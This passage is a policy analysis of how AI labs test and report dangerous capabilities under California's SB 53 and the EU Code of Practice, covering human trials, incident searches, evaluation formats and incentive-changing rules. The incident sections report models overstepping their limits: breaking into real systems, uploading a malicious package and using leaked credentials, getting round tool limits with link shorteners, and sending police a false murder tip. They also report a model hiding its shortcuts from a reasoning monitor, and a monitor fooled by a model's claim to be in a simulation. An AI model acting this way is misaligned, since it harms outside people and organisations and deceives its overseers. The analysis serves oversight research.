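The law is only one possible cause of these changes. In the Claude Opus 4 system card, published in May 2025 before any of the duties began, Anthropic announced its first detailed assessment of a wide range of alignment risks. Meta changed its leadership between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, and the index's reviewers noticed a new attitude to risk afterwards. Meta never signed the EU Code, while xAI signed the safety chapter and published one of the thinnest cards. Two companies are weak evidence of the Code's average effect, but signing was clearly neither necessary nor sufficient for better testing.

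### Fewer trials with people

The labs' reports became weaker in their coverage of trials with people, the most direct test of whether a model helps people with weapons. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had reported such a trial for the leading model the institute examined.

At least three of the companies had earlier been involved in a randomised trial. OpenAI last mentioned one in the system card for GPT-5. Panoplia Laboratories ran a trial in a real laboratory, comparing novices who had several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped to pay for it. Anthropic ran two trials for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. One tested whether the model could act as a creative expert in biology, and in the other, people with doctorates worked out how to reconstruct a difficult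 virus. Less than four months later, Anthropic's evidence for Opus 4.7 consisted of expert probing, long biology tasks and question sets.

Economic theory suggests a lab would avoid this kind of test first. But Anthropic ran its two trials after SB 53 took effect, or so shortly before that it would have known it had to summarise the results. If the law had deterred it from running such trials, it would probably have dropped them for Opus 4.6. Trials with people are also slow. Labs now release models every few months, so a lab may have replaced the model by the time a three-month trial ends.

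The index's researchers found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its dangerous-capability evaluations by June 2026. OpenAI and Google each gave outside testers at most three weeks of continuous access before release. OpenAI's outside testers finished after many employees were already using the model, too late to warn against that use. Meta's outside testers finished before the company used Muse Spark widely in-house.

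### Relying on an earlier model's tests

The EU Code lets signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, between full assessments. They can also skip outside evaluators if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable effort.

These exemptions make sense for small updates. If a new model is weaker than its predecessor on every relevant test, another long trial would probably add little. But small increases can add up over several releases. Suppose a lab treats two models as equally safe when their scores on a short biology test differ by no more than 2 points. If it can compare each new model with the previous one, even when that one was exempt, five releases could raise the score by 10 points without any outside evaluator seeing the change.

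Labs already make similar comparisons in public. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as roughly as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos Preview. Google's short model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of the tests. But both labs also reported new results, and Anthropic gave the UK government's AI Security Institute a version of Opus 4.7 to test before its release, so the comparisons replaced at most some of the testing.

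A less capable model can do more harm if many more people use it. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public, but let only selected organisations use the more capable Mythos Preview. It considered the effect of this wider access, added two ways harm could occur (through other AI developers and through governments that use the model), and concluded that the overall risk had not risen much.

### Assuming that a model is dangerous

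A lab can also avoid a difficult measurement by assuming the worst. OpenAI says in its compliance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for the same reason, then added safeguards that it judged sufficient to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether Opus 4.7 could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, so it kept at least the protections it had introduced in 2025.

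The case for this approach is that unnecessary filters annoy some biologists, while missing filters could contribute to an epidemic. Safeguards can also start immediately, whereas a trial might take months and still be inconclusive. Because the lab has already accepted the worse classification, its staff no longer have a reason to interpret ambiguous results in the model's favour.

The objection is that a lab that has already built safeguards has less reason to find out how dangerous its next model is. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a model is dangerous, safeguards cost 10, and an accurate test costs 4. Adding safeguards without testing costs 10. Testing first, and adding safeguards only if the model is dangerous, costs 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 7 on average, so the lab tests. Once it has built the safeguards, extending them to the next model might cost only 2. Testing first would then cost 4 +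 0.3 × 2 = 4.6 on average, so the lab would do better to skip the test and extend the safeguards for 2.

That is a reasonable saving for the lab, but nobody learns whether the model helps novices slightly or enormously. Without knowing this, people can't judge whether the filters are strong enough or what would happen if a thief copied the model and removed them. Governments also have to decide whether to regulate based on "we can't rule it out" instead of a measurement.

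The record supports both sides to some extent. OpenAI stopped mentioning trials with people while it was treating its models as highly capable in biology. But Anthropic ran large trials after adopting stronger safeguards as a precaution, and Meta's report on Muse Spark devotes about 19 pages to chemical and biological risks. Precautionary classification therefore seems good for safety in the short run, as long as a lab keeps measuring. A rule could let labs add safeguards first but require them to test by a deadline.

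### The break-ins of 2026

Labs also disclosed incidents that were not part of any planned evaluation. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

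In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

SB 53 probably didn't require a report, since the harm appears to have fallen short of the law's threshold, as it did in OpenAI's similar hack of Hugging Face. The EU Code can require labs to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but only to the AI Office, not the public. Anthropic therefore published voluntarily, although the companies its models had attacked might have disclosed the attacks if it hadn't.

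The UK's AISI, an outside tester, found another case when it gave Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving hidden data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and ran the model without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own report on 4 August, so Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret.

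None of these findings came from the tests designed to reveal such behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted network, but it has since added one. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A lab that tests extensively and reports honestly can therefore still miss a serious problem because nobody thought of the right test.

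### Why an incident count depends on the search

Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

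Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The count had risen from three to four because the company looked in more places, without any change in the models' behaviour.

The January incident also happened before Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.6 in February, but the card couldn't have included it because the company didn't find it until August. Readers couldn't tell from the card whether the company had no incident to report, had one it hadn't found, or knew of one and didn't disclose it.

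The incidents a lab finds depend on how it searches as well as how much. Anthropic tested a new automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's claims to be in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. The company's newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test environment and alerts a person. A lab that adds such tools will probably report more incidents than before, and more than a competitor that doesn't, even if its models behave better. Hospitals that scanned more patients for blood clots similarly reported more clots.

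Short reporting deadlines can also make disclosures less accurate. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and it regretted relying on what they wrote. A short deadline would have produced the July account sooner, without the better understanding Anthropic reached by September.

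### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious behaviour. Models had run commands on other people's servers through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and informed the White House and the government agencies involved.

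On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip through a web form about unsolved murders. The model had been inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It claimed to have seen someone matching a description, but the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

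Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticise the company for taking two months to report it. The dates in Fortune's article imply that Anthropic told the police 81 days after the tip, but they don't show when Anthropic noticed it.

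No reporting law appears to have required Anthropic to disclose the tip. Nobody died or was injured, and a false tip is neither a cyberattack nor an attempt to escape the developer's control. Even when SB 53 covers an incident, the developer has 15 days to report it from the day it discovers it. A lab that searched its transcripts once a year could therefore report an eleven-month-old incident on time, and a lab that never searched might never have to report anything.

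California's figures won't show how common such incidents are. There is no official count yet, and the state's first summary, due in January 2027, could report no incidents for a year in which labs publicly disclosed several. Fortune reported that OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September alone. Comparing those six cases with Anthropic's four would be meaningless without knowing what each company searched for and how serious a case had to be to be included.

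### Google's faulty training run

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, described a training run that used a penalty to discourage a model from taking shortcuts. By accident, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

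A monitor that counted only admitted shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement. This is an example of Goodhart's law in a safety test, and Google found the problem only because it also measured what the model did. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifically requires labs to publish a training mistake, although an EU model report might have to mention one that affected a model's risks. Publishing the case also supported Google's own policy, because Google used it to explain why it doesn't normally penalise a model's written reasoning. That made the disclosure easier for Google to make, but it is still just as useful to other labs.

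### An outside review and a resignation

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside assessment of the claim in Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

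Jurkovic and colleagues described their METR review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. No reporting law required the review. The compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would not replace it, because METR assessed whether the evidence supported the lab's conclusion rather than compliance.

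Anthropic let such criticism appear, which counts against the idea that it suppresses bad news in general. But one published review can't show how labs use a veto, because the public would never see a review that a lab blocked. METR also found examples in the internal version that suggested weaker monitoring than the public evidence did, so the public report gave readers too favourable a picture of Anthropic's monitoring.

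Much less is publicly known about OpenAI's reporting process. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism deserves attention because he was well placed to see how the company turned test results into public reports. But "broken" could mean rushed work, ignored warnings or poor management, and the remark alone isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped a test to avoid its result.

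### Whether labs avoided tests on purpose

Labs have kept looking for danger under the new reporting duties. Several described more tests in 2026, including tests for biological weapons, where a bad result brings them little benefit. Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after disclosing its first three incidents, which is hard to explain if it was trying to avoid finding problems.

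The record is consistent with a narrower claim, that labs avoided a few awkward tests, but doesn't prove it. The trials with people disappeared from the reports on the leading models, OpenAI published no manipulation test for GPT-5.5, and its outside testers finished only after the model was widely used inside the company. Cost, frequent releases and precautionary safeguards could also explain the missing trials. OpenAI says it prefers to monitor for manipulation after release. Its outside testing may have finished late because the company wanted to start using the model quickly.

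No public evidence shows that a lab cancelled or refused a test because it might have to disclose the result. This is only weak reassurance, because a decision not to test leaves little for outsiders to find. The best evidence would be an internal record of a planned test that lawyers or managers stopped for that reason. At Meta, evidence that lawyers had interfered with research on children came out only through whistleblowers and a court order.

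## Whether common formats improve measurement

The labs' 2026 reports are fuller than those of 2025, but readers still can't use them to compare models. For example, no rule required OpenAI and Anthropic to set the same biology tasks, allow the same number of attempts or compare their models with the same kind of people. A common format could require all three, but every lab would then repeat any mistakes in the format.

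### The case for standard reporting

A common format exposes omissions. When each lab designs its own report, a reader who finds no mention of a trial with people can't tell whether the lab didn't run one, disliked the result or saw no reason to mention it. If every report has a line for the number of participants, each lab has to fill it in, write "none" or leave an obvious gap. In Dye's model, sellers can safely hide bad news because buyers don't know whether the sellers have any, and a required line removes some of that doubt.

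Outsiders can also compare how hard labs tried to draw out their models' capabilities. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' accounts of this work, called elicitation, with the EU Code's standard. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it could point to flexible limits on the amount of text in hacking tests and to weapons tests that allowed five attempts. Readers could tell from the standard which details to look for in the other seven accounts.

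Common methods also save work, since a lab that has spent months learning how to get a model's best performance can share the technique with other labs. If the format stays the same for several years, researchers can more easily tell whether labs are running more tests or reporting more of the tests they run, which is the main difficulty in comparing labs before and after a law.

### Headings, methods and tests

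How much a common format helps depends on what the labs have in common.

| What every lab shares | What readers can compare | What may stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, such as "help with biological weapons" | Whether each lab covered the topic | The list of risks |
| A method, such as a blind comparison of novices with and without the model | How carefully each lab tested, and roughly how much its model helped | The design of the trials |
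| The test itself, such as one virus-planning task | The models' scores | The tasks, which models eventually solve |

Sharing a test without sharing a method achieves little. Anthropic and METR used different methods on the same test of AI research skills and got very different scores. SB 53 standardises only the headings. The EU Code also sets a quality standard for methods but leaves the choice of tests to the labs.

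### What the EU Code requires of an evaluation

The Code's third appendix, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires "high scientific and technical rigour" and divides this into three properties. In a trial that compares novices with and without a model, they would mean:

- **Internal validity:** the result is right for the people and tasks in the trial. The lab needs enough participants, graders who don't know which group wrote a plan, and questions that were not in the model's training data.
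- **External validity:** the result says something about the world outside the trial. The lab should record how its harmless task differs from making a real weapon.
- **Reproducibility:** another team gets a consistent result from the same data, code and conditions. The lab can give these to the AI Office securely, so it doesn't have to publish dangerous material.

A multiple-choice quiz can do very well on the first and last of these and badly on external validity. Anyone can repeat it and get the same score, but the score is weak evidence of whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

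When eliciting a model's capabilities, testers must match both how customers are likely to use the model and the skills of people who might misuse it. A lab that plans to sell a model with a web browser should therefore test it with one.

Evaluation teams need relevant expertise, shown for example by a doctorate, three years' work in the field or having developed a widely used test. They also need enough computing power, engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations.

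Outside evaluators must also get adequate time and resources, and must be financially independent of the lab and outside its control. If a lab searches early and finds nobody qualified, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Google gave their outside testers at most three weeks in 2026, or about 15 business days. That isn't automatically a breach, because the 20 days are an example and some tests take less time, but the AI Office could reasonably ask why three weeks was enough.

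The safety margin has to cover improvements to the model after the test, errors in the test and the failure of safeguards. If a lab's threshold is a score of 60, and it thinks weak elicitation could hide 10 points and better tools could later add 5, it should act at 45. The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin, so a more confident lab with the same threshold could choose a margin of 5 points and act only at 55. The two labs would treat a score of 50 differently even if they had run identical tests.

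In open-ended testing, testers explore the model without a fixed list of questions, looking for unexpected behaviour and the limits of its abilities. This is the Code's main protection against every lab running the same test and missing the same danger, but two labs' explorations will rarely be comparable.

The freedom that the Code leaves makes evaluations harder to compare across companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds this problem in biological evaluations, where methods, baselines and reporting formats still differ. It adds that labs have mostly tested the standard public version of a model and have less consistently examined other arrangements, such as programmes that give trusted users more access.

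### METR's example framework

A small company may not know how to turn these requirements into a document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025, last updated in November) gives it text to copy. METR placed the text in the public domain and marked which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53, so one document can serve both.

Much of it is more specific than the Code. For elicitation, the company promises to let AI agents keep working until their performance levels off or the cost matches a skilled human's pay for the same task. It also promises to run lighter tests each time effective training computation doubles, and sets a default of 20 business days for a full evaluation.

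A lab could copy a template's text into its compliance framework without changing its testing. In California, though, a large developer must follow its own framework. If the copied text promises to disclose sample sizes, the attorney general can check whether the lab disclosed them. A precisely worded template could therefore weaken the incentive to be vague, if labs adopt its wording.

METR warns against treating the example as a model of good practice, writing, "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art". METR also does not believe that the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels, and does not recommend it apart from the legal requirements. The Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so in METR's view a lab that only copied the example would fall short. Some parts are also unfinished. Under harmful manipulation, METR says that a company should define a measurable tier but leaves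 the tier blank, so the template does not help with a risk for which OpenAI's public compliance framework also has no tiers.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

A format can also change what readers conclude from a test. A lab can test a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests, or the version the public will use, which has refusals and filters. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that labs should report both results.

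A model that can answer 70 of 100 dangerous questions but refuses half of them at random would answer about 35. A weaker model that can answer 40 and refuses none would look slightly more dangerous with safeguards in place. If someone stole both models and removed the safeguards, the stronger one would be much more dangerous. Testing without safeguards estimates what could happen if they fail, and testing with them shows how well they resist the attacks that testers tried.

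Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025 and found that labs rarely reported results both before and after safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic reported only results before safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, from "low-refusal" versions that it didn't define precisely. Google reported only results after safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta wrote one sentence on CBRN risks for Llama 3.1 and didn't make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards, possibly because they had no access to other versions.

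The two results together suggest different actions:

- If the model lacks dangerous abilities and refuses reliably, the lab can probably release it, even with open weights.
- If it lacks dangerous abilities but refuses poorly, release may still be safe, but the lab should fix the safeguards before it builds a stronger model.
- If it has dangerous abilities and refuses reliably, the lab may be able to offer it through its own servers, but must guard the weights.
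- If it has dangerous abilities and refuses poorly, the lab should hold it back.

Bowen and colleagues gave four models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP-Chem, a public test. The questions cover knowledge that could help someone make a weapon but are mild enough that models rarely refuse them. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

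| Model | Correct answers to the mild questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Readers need both columns of results to see that the priority for o1 is to protect its weights, while GPT-4o first needs better safeguards. The first column alone would lead them to treat the two models alike, and the second alone would make o1 look as safe as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

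These conclusions use cut-offs of 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance, which Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call arbitrary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. With a cut-off of 80 per cent for knowledge, all four models would count as lacking dangerous abilities. The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute. The sample of 39 requests is small. If a model complied with 5 of them, or 13 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 6 to 27 per cent, which includes the 20 per cent cut-off. Sampling error can't easily explain the gap between GPT-4o and the other three models, but the study doesn't establish that those three were safe.

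One objection is that a lab needs only one convincing argument for safety, so testing a model's refusals seems wasteful if it can't help anyone make a weapon. Bowen and colleagues reply that the next model may be able to help, and the lab will then need to know whether its safeguards work. Another objection is that a version without refusals would be dangerous if stolen, but they think strict security can address this. They accept that their proposal mainly concerns misuse and does little to reveal a model that deceives its testers.

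The EU Code similarly requires a model report to compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is fully elicited. The report goes to the AI Office, so the public may still see only one of the two results.

### Scoring companies on one scale

The closest thing to a common format for safety frameworks is the scale in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI. The study scores twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. A framework scores zero for any practice it doesn't mention, and "we may" scores lower than "we will".

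Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best provision on each criterion from among the twelve companies would score 54 per cent. Most companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by copying what others have already written, which supports common standards.

Scores for transparency about evaluation results ranged from 0 to 77 per cent. Anthropic scored highest because it promised to share summaries with the public, its staff and its board, and to notify the authorities in some cases. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64 per cent and Google DeepMind 43. All twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The EU Code goes further, normally letting a signatory delay publication by no more than 30 business days if independent evaluators test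 the model after release and follow the signatory's disclosure rules.

The study measured companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. The researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. A company can also score well for setting a threshold far too high to catch any danger. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 because Meta's commitments were more explicit. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of practices, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

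The study scored Anthropic's voluntary policy of May 2025 and left out its compliance framework, so it can't show whether a legally required format improved the company's commitments, let alone its tests. If companies began to write their policies to score well on the scale, better wording alone could raise their scores.

### Blind spots and tests that wear out

Labs that share a test can all miss the same thing. If five labs each design an independent test with a 70 per cent chance of revealing some dangerous behaviour, the chance that at least one lab finds it is 99.8 per cent. If they all use one such test, the chance is 70 per cent. Anthropic's hacking exercises had a gap of this kind before the break-ins of 2026, and other labs would have shared it if those exercises had been the industry's common test.

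In practice, labs' tests share blind spots even without a required format. Nine of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the others scored at most 10 per cent. A format that requires open-ended testing could reduce this gap, while one with only fixed questions would probably preserve it.

Fixed tests also wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a model's score as

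score = true ability + bias + noise / B,

where B is the test's validity, meaning how well its questions distinguish between the best current models. A question distinguishes best when its difficulty is close to what those models can do. As models improve, they solve the easier questions and B falls. If B halves, the noise doubles. A typical random error of 3 points becomes 6, and a 5-point difference between two models may mean nothing.

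A template can keep an outdated test in use. In METR's example framework, the company says it uses industry-standard tests "like Cybench, VCT, and RE-Bench", which cover hacking, virology and AI research. METR cautions that benchmark scores don't translate clearly into real-world harm. A lab that copied the example's wording in 2025 could still be running the same tests years later, even if they were no longer difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their latest models scored close to the maximum on some hacking tests.

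A near-perfect score on a test of a dangerous ability is at least a warning, but the test may not distinguish that model from a stronger one. The EU Code lets a lab skip some evaluations if its new model scores no higher than an earlier safe one on short, state-of-the-art benchmarks. If the earlier model scored 98 out of 100, a much stronger successor might also score 98 and appear equally safe. The lab must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The AI Office could object that the benchmark is no longer state of the art, but someone would first have to notice that it has stopped working.

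Companies may also try to shape the test. Esposito and Zhang argue that the more a score affects regulation or reputation, the more a company gains from influencing which questions count. It can do this without falsifying anything, by including topics that suit its model and retiring questions that don't. Companies in their paper want high scores, but on a dangerous-capability test a lab would want a low one, so it would prefer tasks at which its model is weak. A common test might limit this if independent experts wrote it, but if the largest labs wrote it together, it could give all of them an easy pass.

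Esposito and Zhang's evidence doesn't show that labs have done this with safety tests. Their data come from micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI. People who worked on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter. This fits their claim that good questions become expensive to replace, but it doesn't show how labs choose them.

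They recommend keeping the live questions secret while publishing who writes them, how the organisers check for leaks into training data, and when they retire old questions. Companies that rely on a benchmark to show compliance would also disclose its age and how close models are to solving it. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a test. Sharing materials securely with the AI Office, as under the EU Code, partly solves this if the office has the staff to use them.

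### Whether the standards have changed

Supporters of common formats can reply that standards need not stay fixed. Because the EU Code uses the phrase "state-of-the-art", it can become stricter without any change to its text. A lab must update its model report if better evaluation methods, or signs that an old test no longer reflects the real world, seriously weaken its case that the risk is acceptable. This flexibility protects against outdated tests, but if each lab replaces its tests when it sees fit, this year's score may not be comparable with last year's or with a rival's.

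Formal revision is slower. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter asked the Commission for regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. The Code was published in July 2025, so a two-year schedule would put the first review in mid-2027, after several more generations of models. The copy of the chapter on the Future of Life Institute's page has no revision notice.

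The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on who within a company must manage risk and adds a checklist. This guidance clarifies responsibilities but doesn't update any test. New York rewrote the RAISE Act nine months before it was due to take effect, so there was no experience with reports under it to draw on.

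The AI Office can also learn how labs work without rewriting the Code. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a public list of the decisions behind a safety claim, such as what a lab means by "safe", what it accepts as a conclusive evaluation and when it stops testing. Labs would have to disclose these choices but could still make them freely. One lab might stop after three weeks, and another only when further attempts no longer raised the score. Their scores still wouldn't be comparable, but readers would know which lab had tested more thoroughly.

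## Rules that change the incentive to test

Better reporting formats make it easier to see that one lab tested less than another, but each lab still decides whether to test. A rule gives labs a reason to test if a lab that looks for a danger and finds it is better off than one that never tested. If a rule applies only once a lab has a result, it encourages the lab to report that result, but the lab may be better off not testing.

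Several laws and proposals from the second half of 2026 would change the incentive to test. In September, California enacted SB 813, which covers organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which covers AI auditors. Two months later, a state report recommended much stricter rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that Politico published in October.

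### A duty to run tests

The simplest response to deliberate non-testing is to require the test, as the EU does. Anthropic now supports such a requirement for the United States. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a qualified third party to test every model above a computing threshold. *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that he named four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wrote that the government should block models that fail the tests.

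Anthropic's (2026) framework for legislation, published the same month, would require developers to test for all four risks and publish a summary of the results. The Governor of California's November recommendations differ on who writes the rules. They would have the state set baseline standards and independent testers check models against them. The recommendations cover all AI companies, so the cost could be heaviest for small ones, which would struggle to pay for a long trial with novices.

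A law that requires three specific biology tests can also give a lab good reason to do those three well and little reason to design a fourth. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter of SB 813, warned legislators that technical requirements in a statute may be obsolete before they take effect. It backed a version of the bill that would have created a standing commission of seven members to update the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Legislators dropped the commission and gave a narrower task to the state's Government Operations Agency.

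A regulator could instead make some of the tests unpredictable. Suppose it keeps a list of 20 tests and draws one at random for each release, in addition to those the lab chooses. If a lab has neglected five of the 20, a single draw has a 25 per cent chance of picking one of them. Over four releases, the chance of picking at least one rises to 68 per cent. This would give the lab a reason to keep up all 20 tests, but not to look for dangers outside the list.

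### A duty to list tests not run

A law could also make labs list the tests they did not run and give a reason for each. In Dye's model, silence is safe because outsiders can't tell whether there is a result to disclose, and the list would remove much of that doubt. A lab might explain, for example, that it ran a trial with novices for its previous model but not for this one because it would have taken three months. Readers had no such explanation in 2026, when trials with people disappeared from the reports on the leading models.

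A duty to list the tests a lab hasn't run needs limits, because no lab could list them all. A workable list might cover tests the lab ran on its previous model, tests it started but didn't finish, and tests other large labs have reported. Including every planned test would be riskier, because researchers might stop writing down their plans. The list could also show attackers which dangers a lab hasn't checked, so labs might have to send some entries only to the regulator.

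California has adopted a narrow version of this idea for auditors. Under the statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit report must list whatever the audit was meant to cover but the auditor did not examine, along with significant gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. But the auditor gives the report to the company and doesn't have to publish it. The audits cover a company's internal controls, not what its model can do. An auditor can also keep the list of omissions short by agreeing to a narrow scope.

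### Confidential filing instead of publication

A lab has less reason to avoid a test if it can report a bad result to a regulator without publishing it, because the result then does the lab less harm. In the earlier numerical example, a lab that would lose 30 from publishing a bad result preferred not to test. If it would lose only 5 from a confidential report, its average loss would be 5.5 if it tested and 12 if it didn't.

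The disadvantage is that outside researchers, journalists and rival labs can't check confidential reports. SB 53 already keeps summaries of internal-use assessments confidential, so their value depends on whether officials understand them. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, cite a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Koch's own organisation ran the survey, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents. The article also says the attorney general's office had begun hiring an AI expert.

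Delayed publication could preserve some of the scrutiny. Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days. A lab could likewise report a dangerous capability to the state immediately, then publish the finding once it had added safeguards or after 90 days, whichever came first. This works less well for findings about biological weapons, because some details would still be dangerous after 90 days.

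### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

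A pilot who makes a mistake, such as flying at the wrong altitude, can report it to NASA. NASA's analysts read the report, remove identifying details and return a dated slip as proof of filing. They share the lessons through safety alerts and a public database. FAA rules generally forbid the FAA to use the report against the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot can prove they filed in time and meets the other conditions.

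The table lists the circumstances in which a pilot loses this protection and considers whether an AI scheme could use the same conditions.

| A pilot loses protection if | Could an AI scheme copy this? |
|---|---|
| The violation was deliberate | Yes, but intent is harder to establish in a company, where a manager may have cancelled a test without telling the safety team |
| It involved a crime or an accident | Partly. The scheme could exclude incidents that caused serious harm, but it would have to say how it treats a model's break-in that would be a crime if a person did it |
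| It showed that the pilot was unqualified or not competent | Not directly, because labs need no licence |
| The FAA has found that the pilot broke the rules in the previous five years | Yes, though a large lab might soon lose protection for everything unless the condition covered only similar violations |
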